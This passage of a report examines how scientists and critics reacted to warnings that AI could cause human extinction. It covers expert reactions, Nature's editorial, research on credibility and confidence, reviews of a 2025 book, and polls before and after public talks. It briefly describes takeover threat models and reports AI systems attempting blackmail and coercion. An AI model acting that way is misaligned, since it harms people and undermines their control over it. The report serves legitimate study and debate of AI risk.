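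Adam Becker is a borderline case because he trained as an astrophysicist but works as a science journalist rather than a researcher. Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, interviewed him about his book *More Everything Forever*, which attacks several technological dreams. Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths* quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley has "confused science fiction with science" and that AI overlords and Mars colonies are "distractions from the present". He is plainly hostile to Yudkowsky, and Karpf recalls in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* that Becker wrote a scathing review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book. But *More Everything Forever* was published two years after the TIME essay, so it can't show when he became hostile, and his mention of Mars colonies suggests that he objects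 to much more than airstrikes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former student of Pinker's, signed the March pause letter but not the May statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete". The March letter also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, so he could have signed it without ever expecting extinction, and his later remarks don't necessarily show that he had become less concerned.

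Other outside scientists became more sympathetic to the warnings, or had shared the concern for years. The Center for AI Safety listed political scientists among the signatories of its May statement, along with the physicists, economists and pandemic researchers already mentioned. The astrophysicist Martin Rees published a book about human extinction in 2003, and Pinker criticised him for it in 2018. Scientists could sign the May statement without accepting Yudkowsky's plan, so signing it does not show what they thought of his TIME essay.

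### Computer scientists for comparison

The reactions of computer scientists, whom this report does not count as outside scientists, help show which objections came from expertise in AI and which were more widely shared. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with comments from researchers, collected ten responses to the May statement in its *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Most of the respondents worked on AI, and one was a philosopher.

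| Respondent | Field | View of extinction by AI | Main worry or complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noel Sharkey | AI and robotics | No threat, and no evidence of one | Biased and inaccurate systems already in use |
| Mhairi Aitken | AI ethics | Unrealistic | Technology companies escaping accountability |
| Nello Cristianini | AI | Wants to see a specific path to it | A vague statement |
| Carissa Véliz | Philosophy | Less likely than serious harm to people and democracy | Company heads avoiding urgent problems |
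| Christian Schroeder de Witt | AI | The real threat is abuse by users | Neglect of cybersecurity |
| Oscar Mendez Maldonado | Robotics and AI | Takeover unlikely with current technology | Malicious or careless use |
| Tony Cohn | Automated reasoning | Human-level AI is not imminent, but planning should start | Misinformation and overreliance |
| Andrew Rogoyski | AI | Could be real, but by an unexpected route | Economic shock and false information |
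| Maria Liakata | Language processing | People should discuss and mitigate it | Human misuse and short-sightedness |
| Martyn Thomas | Information technology | Prudent to treat as a threat | Nothing can prevent it |

Only Sharkey and Aitken rejected the danger outright. Most of the others thought something else deserved more attention, a milder disagreement than headlines about a war between "doomers" and sceptics suggest. None of the ten mentioned Yudkowsky, airstrikes or near-certainty, but they were replying to a different document. A press office had also chosen them, so the proportions can't be taken to represent the views of AI researchers in general.

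Two of the responses show a drawback of very mild wording, which left readers less sure of the claim than Yudkowsky's readers were of his. Cristianini, who had worked on AI's social risks for more than ten years, complained that the sentence gave no indication of how eight billion people might die. Mendez Maldonado praised the same document as more realistic than the headlines because he took it to be mainly about people misusing AI. The sentence mentions neither misuse nor takeover, so he was presumably drawing on other material from the organisers.

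Yann LeCun had played down the danger for years. In June, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he considered the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and complex systems, had written in December 2022, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, about the problem of getting machines to do what people mean. She thought the problem was important and that solving it would require understanding intelligence itself.

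In the Munk Debate, a public event held in Canada on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it does not. Tegmark, who trained as a physicist and now works on AI, was the only speaker who came from an outside science. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates (2023), the organiser, reported that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end. Global Nerdy put the sceptics' gain at 4 points, which was enough to win because the debate is decided by which side gains votes.

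On either figure, more than six in ten of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat after hearing two prominent sceptics argue otherwise. They had chosen to attend a debate on the subject, so they were probably more interested in it than most people. There was no comparison group that heard a starker or gentler case, and a vote by members of the public doesn't show how outside scientists, such as chemists, would have voted.

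Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, comes closest to naming extreme claims as a reason for his distrust. He was already sceptical in 2015, when he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023, in *Existential Risk?*, he was puzzled that scientists he "really" respected had signed the May statement. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a later Halloween letter in The Batch, he listed reasons why knowledgeable people warn of AI doom, including the attention they get, the investors they attract and the rules that might burden their competitors. He also wrote that he had seen people begin with mild statements, enjoy the response and become more alarmist.

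Together, the letters suggest that Ng may have lost trust in some of those who warn of extinction, while still thinking the danger was low. He avoided accusing particular people, though, and said that arguments about substance should carry the most weight. His account of how alarmism grows is based on his observations of colleagues, and he gives no data on how common the pattern is.

AI researchers had been dismissing the danger long before 2023. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped promote the May statement, said people used to mock him for worrying about it, PBS reported. He thought some scientists kept quiet for fear of seeming to believe in conscious or magical machines. In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, April 2023), a researcher with ten years in the field blamed the dismissal mainly on culture and history, including earlier cycles of hype that had come to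 nothing. Both explanations come from people who think the danger is real, so they may underrate honest disagreement, but they do show that scorn for the subject did not begin with Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes.

### What the critics objected to

Several critics objected that the warnings did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Cristianini wanted a specific path to that outcome, and Marcus wanted concrete scenarios. Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises in AI, wrote in Undark that there was "no obvious path" from the models of the time to one that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it.

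People who fear AI often reply that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat him. The analogy works only if you already accept that a future AI would be far more capable than humans and would be working against them. Cristianini and Marcus wanted someone to spell out those same steps. Calo's description dates from 2023, and more recent cases of malicious AI agents have narrowed the gap he described but not closed it.

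Many critics also said that the warnings sounded like science fiction. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute responded to Hinton's warnings and the pause letter by writing that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of today (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023). Lajoie and Sridhar opened *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with the "well-known Hollywood plotline" of a superintelligence that threatens humanity. In *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation, a group of European AI researchers wrote that AI that surpasses humans at everything is an even more speculative idea than AI that matches them.

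In her comment to the Science Media Centre, Aitken said that the story of dangerous AI is compelling because it is familiar. This is a better objection than pointing out that a forecast resembles a film, which doesn't make the forecast less likely to be true. Pinker had made a similar argument in 2018, that people judge how probable a disaster is by how easily they can picture it. If Aitken and Pinker are right, the public's readiness to believe in dangerous AI is poor evidence for the danger. Critics would still have to answer the technical arguments.

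Calo also objected that the warnings served the people who gave them, asking why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He argued that calling attention to a hypothetical danger costs a company less than fixing biased software or cutting its energy use, and that describing a product as powerful enough to end the world makes it look worth investing in. Calo accepted that most of the signatories were sincere, but Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

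Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. This is still a reason to regulate AI companies strictly, so they disagreed with the signatories partly about what regulators should look for.

The May statement was more vulnerable to this suspicion of industry because the heads of leading AI companies had signed it, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to shut down those companies' largest computer clusters. It was the softest statement of the spring, and critics still accused it of being marketing, which is evidence against the assumption that softer language would have won them over.

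### Nature's editorial

At the end of June, the editors of *Nature*, one of the journals that outside scientists are most likely to read, sided with the critics. Under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", they wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Because they condemned existential warnings as a class, it is unclear from the editorial whether they disliked the mild warnings in themselves or whether the most extreme voices had lowered their opinion of everyone else, which would be spillover.

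The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied within weeks. Both had a professional stake in the subject, since Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Price had been its academic director. In *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), they rejected as absurd the idea that people can't worry about two things at once. Their larger complaint was that the editors had seriously misjudged risk. They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that the editors had no body of expertise that could put the risk from AI that low.

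Their main example was the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and argued for hours against launching. NASA officials were appalled at the advice, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about 1 in 100.

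For AI, Price and Connelly suggested a stricter standard, taken from commercial aviation. They assumed 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. They considered this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens humanity. By that standard, a sceptic who gives extinction a chance of 1 in 1,000 is tolerating a risk 10,000 times too high. The comparison is loose, since it isn't clear what in AI development corresponds to a single flight, but it does show that doubting the danger is not enough to justify ignoring it.

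Pinker would reject the calculation from the start. In 2018 he wrote that assigning such an event a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 expresses little more than the speaker's confidence. In the Quillette interview he imagined ten things that could happen tomorrow, each leading to ten more, and each of those to another ten. That makes a thousand possible futures after three steps, and nobody should be confident of any one of them. But the chance of disaster is the combined probability of all the futures that end badly, and there might be many. Our ignorance about the future also makes it hard to be sure that the risk is negligible, which is why Price and Connelly thought the editors had overreached.

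They wrote that disrespecting a messenger because you dislike the message is a danger sign, and that good institutions filter out attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. A scientist who dismisses Yudkowsky because airstrikes are abhorrent breaks this rule, but one who trusts him less because 99.5% seems far too confident might not, since overconfidence bears on credibility.

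### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The most common criticism was that the warnings were a distraction, and this is the one researchers have tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

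The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants generally worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones. The experiments averaged 3,600 participants each. By a standard calculation, comparing even two groups of 900 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, so a large distraction effect would have been hard to miss.

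This result is the best evidence so far against Pinker's idea that people have a fixed budget of anxiety, though he was concerned about climate change and nuclear war, a different comparison. It also counts against belief backfire, as does the research on other frightening messages.

However, Hoes and Gilardi surveyed participants about headlines and did not set out to test scientists. They also did not compare a measured warning of catastrophe with a claim of near-certain extinction or a call for airstrikes. Their main results concern worry about AI, not trust in the people who give the warnings.

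The experiments don't refute Calo's version of the charge either. He agreed that people could in theory attend to both kinds of risk, but said that in practice "money and attention are finite." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, which leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing for these effects would require tracking budgets and legislation over several years, which a survey of headline readers can't do.

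Some of those concerned about extinction denied that people had to choose between addressing that risk and addressing present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in Popular Science that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and equally reckless to prioritise them exclusively. Brauner and Chan (2023) made a similar appeal that August in their TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. The experiments support their view for ordinary readers, but do not yet support it for governments.

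### Did anyone change their mind?

A convincing example of an outside scientist becoming more dismissive would be one who took the danger seriously in 2022, took it less seriously after reading Yudkowsky's essay, and named the essay as the reason. None of the critics above fits that description. Pinker, LeCun and Ng had dismissed the danger years earlier. Such critics can still lose trust in a speaker, as Cowen and perhaps Ng did, but their doubts about the danger are not evidence that the essay made them more doubtful.

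Public comments are also unlikely to reveal scientists whose views the warnings changed. Journalists call on people who already have firm opinions, and people with the firmest opinions write essays without being asked. A biologist who had been mildly curious about AI risk might have read the article that mentioned airstrikes and decided that the subject was for cranks, or begun to worry. Either way, she would probably have told only her colleagues. Even if none of the named critics changed their minds, hundreds of less prominent scientists could have shifted in either direction.

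The clearest retreat on record came from Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who signed the May statement, the mildest warning of the spring. Two days after its release, he expressed regret in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), writing that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". He still thought people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots, because such systems affect the physical world directly and a single flaw can compromise many of them at once. By October, in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), he described the doomsayers' vision as the loudest in the debate.

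## Do near-certain estimates cost the speaker credibility?

In experiments, confident people usually start out with more credibility than cautious ones, and lose it when their listeners learn that they were wrong. A physicist might still stop listening when someone tells her that AI is 99.5% likely to kill everyone, even if she has never heard of the proposed airstrikes. She attaches error bars to her own results, and this forecast leaves almost no room for error about something unprecedented.

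### Confident advisers before and after a mistake

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but they favored the less confident one after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. After further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people judge a witness by her calibration, meaning how well her confidence matches her accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about nine times in ten when she says she is 90% sure.

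Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, used a guessing game to test whether near-certain advice makes an adviser less credible. The 184 participants in their first experiment, more than 90% of them students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant also got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure, and was either right or wrong five times in a row. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five guesses. In a second experiment, one group of the 377 participants never learned how accurate the adviser was. The table shows how credible participants found each kind of adviser.

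| What participants knew | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---:|---:|
| The adviser was right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| The adviser was wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Being confident and wrong was the worst combination, but only when participants could see the errors. When they couldn't, they trusted the confident adviser more, moving 93% of the way from their own estimate to his, compared with 60% for the cautious adviser. Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Participants in another group could give up a lottery ticket to find out how accurate the adviser was, and 35% of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one.

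Participants in the first experiment also thought less of the adviser who was confident and wrong than of the one who was cautious and wrong, but there was no clear difference in how far they followed the two men's advice.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that overconfidence put people off when it was stated in words, but not when it showed only in posture and tone of voice. They asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a task. When one candidate said he had done better than the vast majority on a practice round and the other said he had probably done badly, 68% chose the confident one. After learning that both had scored below average, 60% chose the cautious one. When the candidates showed confidence or caution only through posture and tone, 69% chose the confident man before seeing the scores and 67% still chose him afterwards.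 The researchers' explanation is that a loud voice, unlike an explicit claim, doesn't commit the speaker to anything specific that could turn out to be false.

A figure of 99.5% is a very explicit statement of confidence, but nobody can check it until someone builds a superintelligence, which may be decades away. If everyone then survived, a forecaster who had put the chance of extinction in that event at 99.5% would have given survival a probability of 0.5%, while one who had put it at 10% would have given survival 90%, or 180 times as much. If everyone died, nobody would be left to credit the first forecaster, so the direct test can only damage his reputation.

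Until then, listeners are in the position of the group that never learned the adviser's accuracy, so near-certainty might make a speaker more credible. But the effect depends on what the listener already believes, which is why a claim of near-certain extinction destroyed a scientist's trust at once in the earlier Bayesian example. The students had no reason to doubt a confident adviser who had seen a better photograph, because a stranger could plausibly weigh 160 pounds. An outside scientist who considers extinction by AI improbable does have a reason to doubt, and she may also look for other evidence about the speaker, such as his past forecasts. These experiments did not test scientists, however, or forecasts of catastrophe.

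Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments to test the common assumption that people trust a speaker less for admitting doubt, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, when researchers stated the uncertainty numerically, people became less confident in the figure but did not lose trust in its source. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warned that reporting shaky estimates as absolutes "may produce negative sentiment if people end up feeling misled".

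A p(doom) of 10–25% rests on judgement rather than data, unlike a margin of error on a headline statistic. Still, these results give speakers little reason to hide their uncertainty.

### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

The closest check on Yudkowsky's present forecast is how his earlier ones turned out. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) collected some of the bad ones after Yudkowsky had told his followers that the best they could hope for was to "die with dignity". Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent, and thought it might deserve more attention than any other existential risk. He was writing for people already worried about AI, who he thought were deferring too much to Yudkowsky.

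Two of the six examples are predictions by Yudkowsky that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought extinction would follow by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that a small team would write after a few deep insights. It would need little computing power, improve its own code and transform the world soon afterwards. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, and today's large language models depend on enormous amounts of both. Yudkowsky's plan in TIME to control large clusters of chips would make little sense if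 such a program could run without them. But Hanson made mistakes too. As Garfinkel notes, he praised CYC, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky thinks later events support his own side of the debate more than Hanson's.

The remaining examples depend more on Garfinkel's judgement. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about rational choice and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. He complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

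Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better. In the weight-guessing experiment, participants saw every answer their adviser gave in the rounds that tested him, but a list of failures doesn't show how many forecasts were made in total. Six bad forecasts would be damning out of eight but might be an excellent record out of sixty.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people who make no bold claims have no failures to list. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he would correct for that and still give a lot of weight to Yudkowsky's ideas, because good ideas about such an unfamiliar problem are rare.

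Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the exact probability matters to anyone with money to spend. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the probability is 50%, it helps in one out of two, so a funder who accepted the higher figure would value the same work about 5,000 times less.

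Garfinkel later published corrections. He thought he should have either defended his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or dropped it. He also said he had used the first examples that came to mind and might remove the one about coherence arguments. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. When some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, he answered that few people of that age found an organisation and spend years working on such a belief. He also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

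The post clearly shows that a speaker can lose credibility without making a reader dismiss the danger, since Garfinkel distrusted Yudkowsky's number but still took the danger very seriously. In a footnote, he suggested that others might react worse, and that extremely high estimates without strong justification can lead people "to simply dismiss the concerns". He thought people are more easily taken seriously about strange things if they express significant uncertainty. This is almost exactly the claim this report examines, but he offered it as an impression and had no data on scientists or anyone else.

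### The thesis of the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave critics a full argument to judge as well as a forecast. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They were not describing any AI that existed at the time, and they gave no date for its arrival.

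Their argument combines instrumental convergence with the difficulty of checking what goals an AI system has picked up. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wants things, as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. Those wants may differ from what the engineers intended. Evolution, for example, selected humans for survival and reproduction, but we also crave ice cream. They also argue that a superintelligence would win any conflict with us, because it could think much faster than we do, copy itself and invent technology that we can't foresee.

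The word "if" makes this thesis conditional, so the thesis alone does not justify a particular p(doom). Suppose a reader thinks such a machine would be 95% likely to kill everyone, but sees only a 30% chance that anyone will build it by present methods. The risk from that source is 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%. She accepts the book's thesis almost completely, but her p(doom) could still be less than a third of Yudkowsky's. His 99.5% also requires near-certainty that somebody will build the machine before the methods improve. Criticizing that figure therefore does not refute the book.

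### What reviewers accepted and rejected

These four reviewers were more sympathetic to the book than Adam Becker was, and none is known to be an outside scientist. Kraus writes about AI and used to work in AI policy. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* and Transformer's *Book Review* are by writers who follow AI closely. *Book review*, on the Bayesian Investor blog, is by an investor who wrote a master's thesis on neural networks in 1993, so this reviewer has scientific training, but in the field that produced the warnings.

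All four accepted much of the case for danger. The Argument's reviewer agreed that a superintelligence with long-term goals could defeat any human plan to contain it. The investor thought most experts accept the dangers described in the first part of the book but consider them less severe than the authors do. Transformer's reviewer agreed that companies must at some point stop until they know how to make advanced AI safe.

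They doubted that the book had shown doom to be nearly certain. The Argument's reviewer wanted a proper defence of the assumption that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions without also giving it long-term goals. The reviewer's best guess was that the laboratories would build systems superhuman in some respects but far short of general superintelligence. The investor found the book weakest where it disagreed most with mainstream experts, and thought it too quick to dismiss other safety strategies.

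Kraus gave the most detailed objections. He argued that AI companies have engineers who can pause the process, test the results and make changes, whereas evolution had none. Near-future AI might be clever enough to help with alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals we intend, without being dangerous enough to kill people. Better security and automated monitoring could make a takeover harder. He also saw no proof of a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop. He called the 99.5% figure "premature", but added that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

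Even small doubts about each step of an argument make near-certainty about its conclusion hard to justify. If the conclusion depends on four steps, and a reader gives each a 90% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, the conclusion has a probability of about 66% (0.9^4). To reach 99.5%, the reader would need to be about 99.9% sure of every step. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that doom does not depend on a single chain of steps, because many different goals would lead a superintelligence to cause our extinction. But that answer helps only with the steps that have alternatives. If a superintelligence can be built without long-term goals, it doesn't matter how many such goals would be fatal.

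Reviewers sometimes report gaps that aren't in the argument. Transformer's reviewer thought the authors had not explained why a superintelligence would exterminate us even though humans keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that the authors' online notes discuss a similar question about horses, and that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species.

The same reviewer complained mainly about style, calling the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied" and saying that its fantasy-novel flourishes "do not project competence". The reviewer also criticised the authors for describing the enforcement of a treaty in terms of bombing data centres, which is an objection to a drastic remedy and not to their certainty. The commenter who mentioned the horses also asked which of the book's arguments the reviewer disagreed with. The question is fair, because a smug tone doesn't affect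 whether training gives AI the wrong goals. But tone can still make the authors less credible to readers who don't have time to check their reasoning, and most outside scientists probably don't check it.

### The fear of crying wolf

In 2023 some people who took existential risk seriously worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. One of them, who thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, imagined the public looking back from 2028. By then AI would have brought benefits and some serious harms, but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would look as silly as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that many people remember as a failed prophecy. Political leaders would then be hardest to persuade just as the real danger approached. The proposed remedy was to say clearly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might be decades away.

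Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even in a slow decade, so few people would think the warnings foolish. A third view was that impressive, useful products might make the danger seem imaginary. The investor who reviewed the book adds that the news media's habit of exaggerating ordinary storms made accurate warnings about Hurricane Katrina harder to take seriously.

Three and a half years later, the slow decade has not arrived. METR, which tests AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks they can complete is growing rapidly. The Argument's reviewer noted that AI systems had already tried to blackmail, threaten or coerce people, and the malicious agents that Axios mentioned in 2026 fit the same pattern.

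This progress makes it more likely that someone will build a superintelligence soon, but it does not show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which is the part of the thesis that most reviewers doubted. Current practice gives their doubts some support. Kraus found it implausible that the company in the book's story would do no real safety testing, and the leading companies do test their models before release. More than a billion people now use AI, most of them presumably without harm, so the warnings could eventually seem exaggerated despite the fast progress.

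Few forecasts of AI catastrophe have failed, which weakens another charge against the doomsayers, that they have already cried wolf. One writer sympathetic to the warnings asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably shared the writer's views. The TIME essay, the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement gave no date for disaster. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong about that before 2043. Yudkowsky did make a forecast that failed, but it was about nanotechnology.

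A forecast of doom without a date can't miss a deadline, but a scientist may reasonably distrust it because no amount of waiting could refute it. The speaker can best answer this objection by saying which observations would lower the estimate, such as engineers reliably reading and correcting the goals of each new generation of AI.

### What an honest pessimist can say

Even if expressing near-certainty makes a speaker less credible, someone who sincerely believes extinction is 99% likely would mislead people by saying 10%. Garfinkel, who thought near-certain estimates put people off, still called dishonesty "a really bad and corrosive policy". Understating the risk could also lose more trust than it preserved, because a scientist who discovered that a speaker had hidden his real estimate to seem reasonable would have good grounds to doubt everything else he said.

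Asking for too little can mislead in the same way. The Argument illustrates Yudkowsky's position with an aeroplane: if you think it has an even chance of crashing on take-off, you ground it before running tests. Someone who warns that AI may end life on Earth, but asks companies only to accept voluntary audits, seems not to believe the warning. Soares argues more broadly for blunt speech, but this point does not depend on whether bluntness wins political support.

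An honest speaker has some choice about which estimate to report. In his reply to Garfinkel, Ngo distinguished the probability a person reaches by his own reasoning from the one he holds after taking others' views into account. If a speaker's own argument leads him to 99%, but he gives equal weight to informed critics whose average is 10%, his overall estimate is 54.5%. He can honestly report either figure if he says which one it is. Ngo warned against reporting only the overall figure, because people would then defer to others who were themselves deferring, and original arguments would count for less and less.

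Outside scientists are used to separating what a model predicts from how far they trust the model, so reporting both would suit them. It would not help a speaker who has considered his critics' arguments and still arrives at 99%. He can only give his reasons and the conditions his estimate depends on, so that a sceptical biologist can say which step she rejects instead of having to accept or dismiss the number.

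## What happens when researchers hear the arguments and are asked again?

Several teams have tested whether arguments about AI and human extinction change people's minds, by asking for estimates before and after presenting the arguments or by using a similar method. Their participants were people at a public lecture, online volunteers, AI researchers and skilled forecasters. No team recruited outside scientists as a group, although the lecture audience probably included some. One academic has also described his own conversations with dozens of outside scientists.

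### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The talk was the closest thing to an extreme warning in these studies, because the book treats extinction as near-certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. The published account does not mention airstrikes.

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

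In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience anonymously before and after the event. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed both polls with answers that could be matched. Their mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 chose the same range again.

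The people who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The self-described experts were the only group whose average fell, and it fell because two people lowered their answers. If people who change their answers are equally likely to go up or down, two of them will both go down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of Kestin's counterarguments than newcomers did. That is possible, but two people are too few to test it.

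Some of the audience must have been outside scientists. Eight people were faculty or academic researchers, and 23 worked in a scientific field outside academia. The poll did not record which field, so a few may have worked in machine learning. Kestin and Soares compared the 25 people with a university affiliation, including students and staff, with the other 64, and found no significant difference in their estimates or in how much those estimates changed. But with groups of that size, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about two-thirds of a standard deviation or larger. The poll could therefore have missed a noticeably worse reaction among academics.

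The larger problem is that the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a very alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence before Soares began. Any scientists whom the airstrike proposal had put off the subject would have stayed home. Another 40 people answered the first poll but have no matching answer in the second, and anyone who left early in irritation would be among them.

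The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an hour on some other topic. Some may have felt social pressure to give the speaker a higher number, which anonymity reduces but does not remove. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and he had an obvious interest in a good result.

The poll could have missed people becoming more dismissive. It had no question about whether they trusted Soares, so it could not detect a loss of credibility. It also put every estimate below 5% into one range, so a sceptic whose estimate fell from 4% to 0.1% during the talk would have ticked the same box both times. Many scientists probably start out in that range.

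### How much do answers move anyway?

People often change their estimates of AI risk for no clear reason. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 members of the American public, most of them in one main round. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%.

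One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. It was also the third worst at raising their estimates, so their answers weren't completely random, but their ratings were clearly very noisy. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut his estimate from 26% to zero.

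If each of the ten Harvard experts had the same 15% chance of moving down as a member of the public reading a paragraph online, two or more would have moved down about 46% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions in different settings, but it suggests that the experts' fall needs no special explanation.

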